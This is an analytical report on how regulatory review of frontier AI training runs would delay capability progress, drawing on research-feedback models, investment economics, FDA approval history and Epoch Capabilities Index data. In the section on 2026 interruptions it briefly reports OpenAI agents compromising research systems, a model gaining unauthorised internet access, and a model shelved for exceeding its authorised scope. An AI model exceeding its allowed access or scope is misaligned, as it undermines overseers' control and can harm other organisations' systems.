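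Estimates of r come from comparing past improvements in software with the growth in research effort. For image recognition, the estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards for improvements that these figures leave out, and their best guess is 1 to 4. But past researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, the best guess falls to between 0.5 and 2.

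Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. In their model, the proportional growth of software depends on

(AI used in research)^p / (current level of software)^β

The returns r equal p / β, where p represents the help that researchers get from AI and β the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. A review delays the help but not the difficulty, since researchers face harder problems as soon as they have solved the easier ones. If only the help is delayed and other research inputs grow steadily, the long-run lag of the approved frontier is τ / (1 − r) for r below 1. Here r replaces φ in the formula for the lag, and the two are equal when β is 1, as the simple equation assumes. At the bottom of the range, r = 0.4, a 3-month review causes a lag of 5 months. At the median of 1.2, no constant lag exists.

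These estimates describe a future in which AI does all AI research. While people still do much of it, better models speed up only part of the work, so the feedback is weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current feedback by multiplying the strengths of the links around each loop. For example, if a 1 percent better model speeds up research by 0.6 percent, and 1 percent faster research improves the next model by 0.5 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.3. The paper's rough calculation suggests that current loops are too weak to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. This puts φ below 1 in the delay equation for now, so a 3-month review would cause a constant lag of more than 3 months.

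Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might get much better at benchmarks for AI research without improving as much at other economically valuable work, so a forecaster could see strong feedback in one measure of the frontier and weak feedback in another.

AI developers have published figures on their own use of AI, which rose steeply in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the first release of its coding tool, Claude Code. Code output per person rose eightfold. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Much of the rise came after late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access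 to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so research becomes only 1.8 times as fast. If effective compute grew 15-fold over the same period, φ would be ln 1.8 / ln 15, or about 0.2, and a 3-month review would cause a lag of 3.8 months. If coding took 80 percent of the time, research would become 3.3 times as fast, φ would be about 0.44 and the lag would be 5.4 months. Even these estimates may be too high, because some of the extra code may not be useful and researchers may have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

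Computing power is also central to the sceptics' case. If companies found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and larger experiments, a larger AI workforce with the same chips would achieve much less than past trends suggest. Eth and Davidson leave this question open, but reply that more efficient algorithms also let experiments use less computing power, and that researchers can often predict the results of large experiments from small ones. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. On that view, feedback might be strong for a while, but growth would slow again before a fixed review could add delay over many rounds.

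Other research inputs could strengthen the loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a second feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years when software research is fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors is automated.

Faster progress alone is not evidence that φ has passed 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that research can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Self-amplification can also occur across an industry whose companies share improvements, even if no single company's loop is strong enough to sustain it. A review that covers one developer might therefore miss much of the feedback. Two of Cunningham's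 co-authors point out in notes published by METR (2026) that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for very different things, so applying the term to a process doesn't establish that φ has passed 1 either.

### Improvements that need no new training run

A permit to train delays only the part of the loop that passes through new training runs. While they wait, developers can improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or divides a task among several copies. They can also write better instructions or make the model cheaper to run, so that more copies can work on research. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such improvement often had the same effect in a particular field as five times more training compute, and occasionally a hundred times more.

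Suppose the total feedback strength is 0.8, but half of it comes from improvements that developers can use immediately. Only the other 0.4 passes through the three-month review. Researchers then fall behind by 0.4 × 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 6 months, and newly approved models arrive 9 months late instead of 15. The lag is still three times as long as the review because delaying new models also slows the research that produces better tools.

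Developers would probably shift their effort towards work the rule didn't restrict. Eth and Davidson expect a training bottleneck to create strong incentives to find other ways of improving AI, such as modifying parts of existing models. Whether a permit would cover such changes depends on how the law defines a training run. Under a 9-month limit on research use, a company could presumably build new tools around an old model, but a newly fine-tuned version of that model might have to wait another 9 months.

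## Investment during the wait, and the evidence from drug approvals

The calculations so far assume that companies keep buying chips at their usual rate while they wait for approval. But the wait may reduce that spending, because a new model starts earning revenue later, its hardware loses value in the meantime, and the developer may need that revenue to pay for its next cluster. No permit system for training has existed long enough to show how AI investors would respond. The closest well-documented case is US drug approval, which became much faster in the 1990s.

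### What a late payment is worth

Money that arrives later is worth less, because investors could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If they require a return of r a year, a payment that arrives τ years late keeps this share of its value:

e^(−rτ)

For a required return of 15 percent and a wait of 3 months, this is

e^(−0.15 × 0.25) ≈ 0.963

so the revenue loses 3.7 percent of its present value. The 15 percent is an assumption. At 10 percent, which would suit a large and profitable company, the loss is 2.5 percent. At 30 percent, which a risky start-up might have to offer, it is 7.2 percent.

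Profit can fall by a much larger share than revenue if the company pays for its hardware before the wait. Suppose a cluster costs $10 billion and the company expects revenue from its models with a present value of $12 billion. A 3-month wait reduces that revenue by $0.44 billion but leaves the cost unchanged, so expected profit falls 22 percent, from $2 billion to $1.56 billion. A company that expected less than $10.4 billion in revenue without the wait would now lose money and would probably not build the cluster.

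A company that knows the length of the review in advance can avoid most of this loss. If it arranges to receive and pay for the chips 3 months later, its costs come later along with its revenue, and it loses 3.7 percent of its profit, or $0.07 billion. If it files early enough for the review to add no delay, it loses nothing.

### The cost of an idle cluster

A $10 billion cluster would be large but realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing stock grows 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be worth about $40 billion by December 2026, and the cluster would be a quarter of the total.

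Owning the cluster costs money even when it is idle, partly because its chips lose value as better ones reach the market. At the rate of hardware progress that Sevilla and colleagues estimated, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, so older chips lose about a quarter of their value a year even if they still work. Over 3 months, the cluster loses about $0.68 billion in value. The investors' required return of 15 percent adds $0.38 billion, for a total of $1.06 billion, or about $350 million a month. If the company instead spreads the purchase price evenly over five years, as an accountant might, the total is about $290 million a month. Neither figure includes electricity, since idle chips use much less.

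In practice the company would put the chips to other uses, such as serving customers with its existing models, running small experiments or renting the cluster out. The table shows how much of the $1.06 billion the company would still lose, depending on how much of the cluster's cost these uses cover. The last column assumes that the company has a fixed budget and that the loss raises the price of every cluster by the same percentage, so the company can afford less compute.

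| Share of cost covered by other work | Loss over 3 months | Loss as a share of the purchase price | Extra lag at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.06 billion | 10.6 percent | 23 days |
| 50 percent | $0.53 billion | 5.3 percent | 12 days |
| 80 percent | $0.21 billion | 2.1 percent | 5 days |
| 100 percent | None | None | None |

The extra lag is short and does not grow, because the review raises the price of each cluster by the same percentage. Where a company falls in the table depends mainly on demand. If customers want more computing power than it can supply, a cluster waiting for a permit can earn nearly its full cost. Otherwise, the company may struggle to find work for thousands of chips for only 3 months. It has also paid for fast connections between all the chips, which a large training run needs but most other work does not.

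### When one model pays for the next

The lag becomes longer if companies buy new clusters with the revenue from earlier models. Suppose that a share w of the spending on each cluster comes from such revenue, which is proportional to past spending on clusters. The rest comes from investors, who increase their funding 2.2-fold a year whatever happens. If revenue arrives 3 months late, the amount available on any date is lower by a factor of 2.2^0.25, or 1.22. The company buys a smaller cluster, which later earns less, so the cluster after that is smaller again. Spending eventually settles at this fraction of what it would have been:

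(1 − w) / (1 − w / 1.22)

| Share of spending financed by earlier models | Spending, relative to no review | Extra lag at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 96 percent | 0.3 months |
| 50 percent | 85 percent | 1.2 months |
| 90 percent | 38 percent | 7.2 months |
| 100 percent | Keeps falling | Keeps growing |

This lag adds to the run's own 3-month delay. Like the lag from research feedback, it builds up over several rounds and then stays constant unless the loop supports itself entirely.

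In the last row, the company has no outside money, so the serial formula applies. Suppose it normally pays for a new cluster every 24 months, using revenue from the previous one. A 3-month review stretches this interval to 27 months, and spending then grows 2.0 times a year instead of 2.2. If the other sources of growth in training compute continue as before, frontier training compute grows 4.6 times a year instead of 5.

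Outside investors do not necessarily prevent this. If they wait for the returns on one stage before funding the next, as Epoch AI expects, their money arrives late too. The company's situation is then close to the one in the last row, even if its own sales cover little of its spending. If investors commit money several years ahead, a 3-month wait for revenue has little effect on how much the company can build.

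### Equal and unequal delay among rivals

The analysis so far assumes that a delayed model earns the same revenue, only later. That is reasonable if every developer faces the same wait. Suppose company A's model would be the best available for 49 days before rival B overtakes it, which is about the typical lead at the frontier in recent years. If both wait 90 days, A still leads for 49 days. The models that replace theirs are also delayed, so neither company has less time to sell.

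If only A has to wait, a 30-day delay reduces its lead to 19 days. With a 90-day delay, A releases its model 41 days after B and never leads. If half of A's expected revenue depended on having the best model, A loses that half, compared with 3.7 percent when both companies wait. A would then find it much harder to raise money for its next cluster. The delay affects the frontier less than it affects A. The frontier advances only 49 days late, because B's model then matches or passes A's, and investors may move their money from A to B.

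Waits can differ even when the law sets one review period for everyone, because some companies can file earlier than others. Reviewers may also take longer over something they have not seen before.

Medical devices provide evidence of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices before companies can sell them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in the approval process than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. An earlier version of the study used 847 approvals across 249 product categories from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

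Stern estimated that this extra delay costs a company at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports her estimate that the delay equals 16 to 21 percent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, which implies about three to four years without competitors. An AI company with a 49-day lead would lose a far larger share of its lead to the same delay.

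How new a device's technology was had little to do with how long approval took. Approval became faster after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that the first applicants waited longer because neither they nor the FDA knew exactly what the agency required. An AI regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its tests before it receives the first application. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, possibly because they find a long wait harder to finance, although they may have had other reasons to avoid new markets. Earlier studies of drugs had found that early entrants were approved faster, so pioneers don't always wait longer.

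### Faster drug reviews after 1992

American companies have had to apply for approval of new drugs since 1938. At first, a company could sell its drug if the FDA didn't respond within two months. From 1962, companies also had to prove that a drug worked, and applications could grow to hundreds of volumes, according to the FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present*. By the early 1990s, approval took about two years.

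The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 was meant to shorten review times. Drug companies began to pay fees, and in return the FDA hired more reviewers and accepted targets for how quickly it would review applications. By 2007 the agency aimed to review 90 percent of applications for priority drugs, which offered a significant improvement, within 6 months, and 90 percent of all other applications within 10 months, according to FDA's *CDER Data Briefing 1996-2006* (2007).

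Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) compares this fall with the fall expected without the acts (PDUFA), and attributes about two thirds of it to PDUFA. Most of PDUFA's effect came in its first five years.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. They found that each additional 100 FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, and that the amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from fees. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), Carpenter said the effect of hiring was already visible several years before the law passed. On this account, the law sped up approval mainly by paying for more reviewers, which Congress could also have done with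 taxes.

The improvement did not last for every kind of drug. For new active ingredients without priority status, the median time to approval rose from 15.1 months in 1996 to 24.7 months in 2004, then fell to 13.7 months in 2006. The FDA's own work took a median of only 16.0 months in 2004. Total approval time also includes the time companies take to answer requests for more information, so a regulator can keep its own reviews fairly short while applicants wait much longer. These medians cover only 12 to 35 drugs a year and vary a lot.

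### A one-time surge or a higher rate

If slow review had only made drugs late, speeding it up would produce a temporary surge in approvals as the agency cleared its backlog, and approvals would then return to their old yearly rate. If slow review had also reduced the rate at which companies developed drugs, approvals would stay above the old rate after the surge. In the AI example, the yearly rate of approvals corresponds to the slope of the frontier, and the surge corresponds to recovering a constant lag.

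The size of the surge is easy to estimate. Before the law took effect, the FDA approved about 24 new molecular entities a year, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before. If approval becomes 10 months faster and companies keep submitting at the same rate, the FDA should approve about 20 extra drugs during the change:

24 a year × 10/12 of a year = 20

The table gives yearly averages calculated from the FDA series.

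| Period | New molecular entities approved per year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1992 | 24 |
| 1993–1995 | 25 |
| 1996–1999 | 39 |
| 2000–2010 | 23 |
| 2011–2022 | 42 |

Approvals peaked at 53 in 1996, then fell to 39 the next year and 17 in 2002. BioCentury's *FDA approved 50 NMEs in 2024* (2025) instead gives 59 for 1996. From 2000 to 2010, the average was slightly below its level before the law, as we would expect if the lag were constant.

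But the surge was too large to come from faster review alone. From 1996 to 1999 the FDA approved about 60 more drugs than it would have at the old rate, three times the expected 20. Companies were also submitting more new drugs. According to the FDA briefing, the agency accepted 45 applications for new molecular entities and new biological products in 1996, but only 23 in 2002. Faster review may have encouraged companies to apply sooner, but they must have started most of the research before the law existed. In a press release at the time, though, FDA (1997) called the record number of approvals in 1996 a clear sign of PDUFA's success.

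The return to the old rate is also hard to interpret because companies were spending much more on research. FDAnews' *GAO*, an article on a Government Accountability Office report, reports that spending rose from $16 billion in 1993 to nearly $40 billion in 2004. Over the same period, applications for new molecular entities rose by only 7 percent. If research was becoming less productive for scientific reasons, faster review might have raised output above what it would otherwise have been, but not above the old average.

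Later spending is a simpler explanation for the higher approval rate since 2011 than a delayed effect of faster review. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports that by 2019 the industry was spending about ten times as much per year as in the 1980s, after inflation. Developing a medicine takes 10 to 15 years on average, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Profile 2008*, from the drug companies' trade association PhRMA. Research that companies started in the mid-1990s because of the new law should therefore have produced drugs between about 2005 and 2010, when approvals were still low. The FDA's count also changed in 2004, when it began to include some biological products that another part of the agency used to approve. The higher rate has continued, with 55 approvals in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to BioCentury's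 *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026).

### How research spending responded

Approvals reflect scientific luck as well as investment, so some economists have looked at research spending directly. Vernon, Golec and colleagues (2009), in *An exploratory study of FDA new drug review times*, used survey data from seven large US drug companies for 1990 to 1999. After controlling for factors such as profitability and cash flow, they estimated that a 10 percent cut in approval times raises research spending by 1.4 to 2.0 percent. By that estimate, the faster reviews under PDUFA raised the companies' research spending in the 1990s by 5.0 to 7.2 percent, or $3.2 billion to $4.6 billion in 2005 dollars.

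To apply this to a new AI review, we have to convert percentages into months, because a wait that starts at zero has no percentage increase. Ten percent of the 24.2-month approval time in 1991 is about 2.4 months, so a further 3 months would reduce spending by about 1.7 to 2.5 percent. Waiting 3 months at a required return of 10 percent also reduces a payment's value by 2.5 percent, so investment in drugs appears to fall by roughly as much as discounting alone would suggest. If AI companies reacted the same way, and training compute fell by the same percentage as spending, the frontier would be 4 to 6 days further behind.

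The estimate uses at most 70 yearly observations, from seven companies over ten years. Because approval was getting faster throughout the industry, anything else that encouraged research during the decade could also have affected the result, unless the controls captured it.

Other studies measure profits instead of research. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, calculated that PDUFA raised producers' gains by $11 billion to $13 billion, which increased the returns to innovation. They published a later version as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). Higher returns give companies a reason to do more research, but the figure does not show how much more they did.

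The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found that companies had on average one fewer drug in development for types of disease where the FDA had taken 3 months longer to review past drugs. This may overstate the effect of waiting, because diseases that are hard to treat could lead to both slower reviews and less research.

The largest response comes from medical devices. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device types that the FDA moved from its strictest category to the middle one. Patent filings and submissions to the FDA rose by 200 percent compared with similar devices whose category did not change. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that the new rules caused the difference. But the change removed far more than a wait. Companies in the strictest category have to carry out clinical trials, and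 approval costs them an average of $75 million, compared with $24 million in the middle category. A 3-month AI review with modest paperwork would be closer to the faster drug reviews than to this change. A review that required expensive new tests before each run could reduce investment much more.

### How far drugs resemble AI models

Drug companies mostly develop their products in parallel. A new heart medicine seldom has to wait for the approval of the last one, whereas AI developers often use one model to plan or build the next. The history of PDUFA is therefore evidence about how waiting affects investment, and how it affects output when projects are independent. It provides almost no evidence about waits that repeat with each generation of models or that slow AI research itself.

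The costs of waiting also differ between drugs and AI. Drug patents expire, so a longer review can shorten the time a company sells its drug without competition from copies. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes the same problem for medical devices in the European Union, where no law restores the lost time. An AI model's best sales period ends when a better model arrives, and a review that applies to every company delays that model too. Such a review could therefore cost AI investors less per month of delay than it costs drug companies. A delay for only one AI company could cost much more, since rivals replace AI models within weeks or months. Large drug companies can also fund research with revenue from products that sell for years, while an AI company that relies on its newest model for revenue is more exposed to a delay.

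Even if new drugs did build on one another, nobody could have detected it from approvals. Suppose each drug took 150 months to develop, including the review, and depended on the one before. Taking 10 months off the review would have raised output by 7 percent, or fewer than two drugs a year. Yearly approvals ranged from 17 to 53 in the decade after the law, so a change that small would not have been noticeable. By contrast, in the serial example with AI models 6 months apart, removing the 3-month review would raise the frontier's growth rate on a logarithmic plot by half.

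## Telling a lag from slower growth in capability data

Before a review rule exists, a forecaster has to guess how much training runs will depend on one another and how investors will respond. Once developers have worked under the rule for a while, an analyst can check whether the gap between the frontier and its earlier trend stays constant or widens.

### The procedure

The analyst should choose a measure before the rule takes effect, because different measures can give different answers. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on two specialised versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 points in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Results can also depend on a model's settings. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But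 Its Head Gets Dumb*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads a rival index from Artificial Analysis at maximum effort but ties with its competitors at the next setting down.

Training compute is the measure closest to what a permit would regulate, but developers seldom disclose it. The full Epoch Capabilities Index reflects better algorithms as well as compute. It jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, assumes for simplicity that a single number can describe a model's capability. On the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

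The next step is to fit a straight line to the models that set a record when they came out. The analyst should compare later models with this line only on the dates of new records, because between records the best score stays flat while the line keeps rising. For example, on August 31, 2026, the best model was about 2.7 points below Epoch AI's trend line. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was above the line.

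The analyst then leaves out the first review period. When the rule begins, the frontier falls behind by the length of the first wait, whatever happens afterwards. Including this period would make the trend line too flat, so a constant lag would look like slower growth.

If the review comes before training, the drop appears in public data long after the law takes effect. Suppose the rule starts on January 1, 2028, and a model needs 210 days from the start of pre-training to release, as in the earlier schedule. Models already in training then keep coming out until late July, and the first reviewed model, delayed by 90 days, comes out on October 27. The period to exclude runs from July 29 to October 27, and the comparison starts after that. If the review came before release instead, the comparison would start 90 days after the law takes effect.

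With those dates fixed, the analyst can fit

score = a + b × t + c + d × (t − t₀)

where t is the release date in years and t₀ is the end of the excluded period. The terms with c and d apply only to models released after t₀. The old trend rises b points a year, c is the jump at t₀, and d is the change in the yearly rise. The initial lag is −c / b years, and growth has slowed by a share of −d / b. Under a constant lag, d is zero.

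A lag that feeds back through research can take years to reach its full length, so a negative d in the first few years does not prove a permanent slowdown. If the government later shortens the review, a temporary surge of records would suggest a constant lag, as it would with drug approvals.

### A worked example on the Epoch Capabilities Index

From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 models in turn set a record on the index. All were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The line that Epoch AI fitted to them rises 14 points a year. A 3-month lag therefore costs

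14 × 0.25 = 3.5 points

and growth 20 percent slower costs

14 × 0.2 = 2.8 points a year

The second figure assumes that the index slows by the same percentage as training compute. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the index would slow by less.

| Time since the effect began | Gap under a constant lag | Gap under slower growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 12 months | 3.5 points | 2.8 points |
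| 15 months | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 years | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 3 years | 3.5 points | 8.4 points |
| 5 years | 3.5 points | 14 points |

The two gaps are equal after 15 months, and before then slower growth even looks like the milder of the two.

The 13 records also scatter around the line, typically by about 1.2 points (the standard deviation). GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below the line, the same gap that a release delay of almost two months would produce.

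The index also changes. Epoch AI first gave Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 points and later 153.1. In November 2026 it switched to a new statistical method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says provides better-justified estimates of uncertainty. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about 1 point on average. It puts GPT-6 Astra at 169, where Lee had 166. This 3-point difference is nearly as large as the effect of a 3-month lag, so an analyst should take every score from the same edition of the index.

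Even the slope of the old trend is uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 13 to 18. The current estimate of 14 uses data up to September 1, 2026, and newer models have scored above that trend. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, set a record of 174. The trend predicted about 168, and the top of the 90 percent range for a new record was 173.9. Adding the November scores of Fable 5.2 and Astra to the 13 earlier records would raise the fitted slope to about 16. This calculation mixes two editions of the index, but it shows that two strong models can move the baseline by more than half of the 2.8 points a year the analyst is trying to detect.

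### How many years of data are needed

The scatter sets a minimum for how long the test takes. With 13 records, the old slope has a standard error of about 0.6 points a year, meaning that the estimate typically misses the true slope by about that much. Records have come about seven times a year. If they keep coming at that rate for D years after t₀, the standard error of the new slope is

1.2 / √(7D × D² / 12) ≈ 1.6 / D^1.5

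To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change at 95 percent confidence, the change must be about 2.8 times its own standard error. A slowdown of 2.8 points a year is thus detectable once the combined standard error falls to 1:

√(0.6² + (1.6 / D^1.5)²) = 1

This gives a D of about 1.6 years. The table also includes other slowdowns and a case where the review leads developers to release fewer, larger improvements.

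| Growth slower by | Change in yearly rise | Data needed with 7 records a year | Data needed with 3 records a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.4 points | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 20 percent | 2.8 points | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 33 percent | 4.7 points | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |

Detecting a 10 percent slowdown would require a combined standard error of at most 0.5, but uncertainty in the old trend alone contributes 0.6. A longer record from before the rule could reduce that error if the trend had been steady, but waiting longer after the rule starts can't.

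The time before t₀ must be added to this. With seven records a year, an analyst would need almost two years from the start of a release review to detect a 20 percent slowdown, and about two and a half years from the start of a review before training.

These waits are minimums because they assume the old trend would have continued without the review. In April 2024, with no review in force, growth on the index sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year. If a review had cut growth by 20 percent from that month, the index would have risen about 12 points a year, and an analyst using the old trend would have concluded that the review sped up progress. A more realistic wait is three years or more, and even then another change of trend could spoil the test.

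### The interruptions of 2026

Several interruptions in 2026 might seem to offer an early test.

| Interruption | What stopped | What continued | Length | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Other research, including tests of new safeguards | 2 weeks | GPT-6 Astra, September 3 |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Reinforcement learning for future versions of Astra | Smaller runs and evaluations | Until August 28 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3 |
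| OpenAI, from September 20 | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models and security tests | 11 days | GPT-6.2, November 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Work on its successor | Permanent | GPT-6.2, November 17 |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks | Claude Fable 5.1, September 1 |
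| Claude Fable 5, after its June 9 launch | Access to the finished model | Development of later models | 19 days | Claude Sonnet 5, June 30 |

OpenAI's summer pause followed an incident in which its agents compromised its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would hold its largest training run while smaller ones went ahead. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, which was 39 days after it first shut down the service used for training, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. GPT-6 Astra came out six days later. The held run was for later versions, so we can infer little from that release date about how much time OpenAI lost to the hold.

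OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how the company reassigned chips after it imposed stricter security rules on Astra on August 7. In the following week, the number of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra had used about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. A permit that delayed only the largest runs might similarly shift most of their computing power to other research instead of leaving it idle.

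The new safeguards also require computing power for as long as they are in use. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If the same percentage applied to all training compute, each run would be smaller by a factor of 1.2, which is a constant lag of 1.4 months at fivefold annual growth. The percentage actually applies to only part of the work.

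OpenAI began its second pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the discovery of this access to September 20. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For more than three weeks after training resumed, outsiders who relied on company announcements could not have told a short pause from a long one.

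OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model was finished. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Earlier versions had come out about 52 days apart, but one longer interval could easily be chance.

Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post published on August 31, and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. Fable 5's suspension was imposed from outside the company, under the export control order that De Mooy describes. The suspension did not change the index, which dates a model by its launch even if customers later lose access.

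### Why these cases reveal little about a recurring review

The interruptions were too short to show up in the index. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, a complete two-week stop would leave the index 0.5 points below trend and an 11-day stop 0.4 points, both well within the scatter of 1.2. Even a complete 39-day stop would leave it only 1.5 points below. The actual shortfalls were probably smaller, since the companies stopped only part of their work. If anything, the index has since risen faster than expected. GPT-6 Astra's November score puts it about 3 months ahead of the old trend, and Fable 5.2 is about 5 months ahead. These models might have arrived even earlier without the pauses, so their scores don't show that pauses are harmless.

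Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have progressed without its pause. Anthropic, its closest rival, is a poor comparison because it also interrupted part of its training that summer. The companies mostly chose what to stop and when to restart, so they could protect the work closest to release. A developer waiting for a permit would have less choice, although it would know the length of the wait in advance.

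Even a longer pause would not have answered the main question, because a single interruption affects c in the equation, while d depends on repeated waits. Anthropic's recent delay of at least six weeks is closer to the running example because it postponed pre-training, but it is also a single event. The delayed model has not come out, so the index cannot yet show any effect.

### Rivals outside the rule

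If a rule covers only some developers, progress by the others can hide its effect. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 records behind the index's trend, but how much removing its models would have set back the frontier varied greatly over time. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 points and the best model from any other company had 155.9, so the frontier without OpenAI would have been about 5 months behind. Seven weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with 162.5 points, and the frontier would have been the same without OpenAI's models.

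The same problem would arise with a rule that covered only American companies. On July 16, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 6.1 points below the trend, or about 5 months behind. Suppose a US rule slowed American developers by 20 percent while Chinese developers kept gaining 14 points a year. The American lead would shrink by 2.8 points a year, and after 2.2 years Chinese models would set the records. From then on the index would rise at its old rate, even though American companies were falling further behind their own trend. If the rule instead delayed American models by a constant 3 months, American companies would keep a lead of about 2 months.

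When a rule covers only some developers, an analyst can track covered and uncovered developers separately. If both groups speed up because of better chips or a new training method, the difference between them still shows the rule's effect. But investors and researchers may move to uncovered developers, which would make the comparison overstate the effect. If uncovered developers depend on ideas from covered ones, they slow down too, and the comparison understates the effect.

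### Unreleased models, computing power and benchmark ceilings

The index includes only models that outsiders can test, so it tracks the public frontier. OpenAI was already running experiments on Astra by July 20, at least 45 days before release. A company could make up part of a training delay by shortening this internal period, and the public data would then understate how far the delay had set back the internal frontier. Restricted access has a similar effect; PYMNTS reports that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. A regulator could ask developers to record when each training run starts and ends, which would give analysts better dates than public releases.

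The supply of computing power may change at the same time as the rule. Bogaart and colleagues report that newly added AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since then. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If such supply changes cut growth in training compute from 5 times to 4 times a year, and the index slowed in proportion, the index would rise 2 fewer points a year. An analyst could mistake this for most of a 20 percent slowdown caused by reviews.

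Adjusting for computing power helps only if the rule did not affect computing power. If reviews made investors buy fewer chips, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. A better approach is to use forecasts of chip supply made before the government announced the rule.

Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models answer nearly every question correctly, because a better model can't score much higher. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known security flaws into working attacks. The Epoch Capabilities Index lets Epoch AI compare models over periods in which single benchmarks reach their ceiling, but the index still needs harder benchmarks to replace the ones that do.

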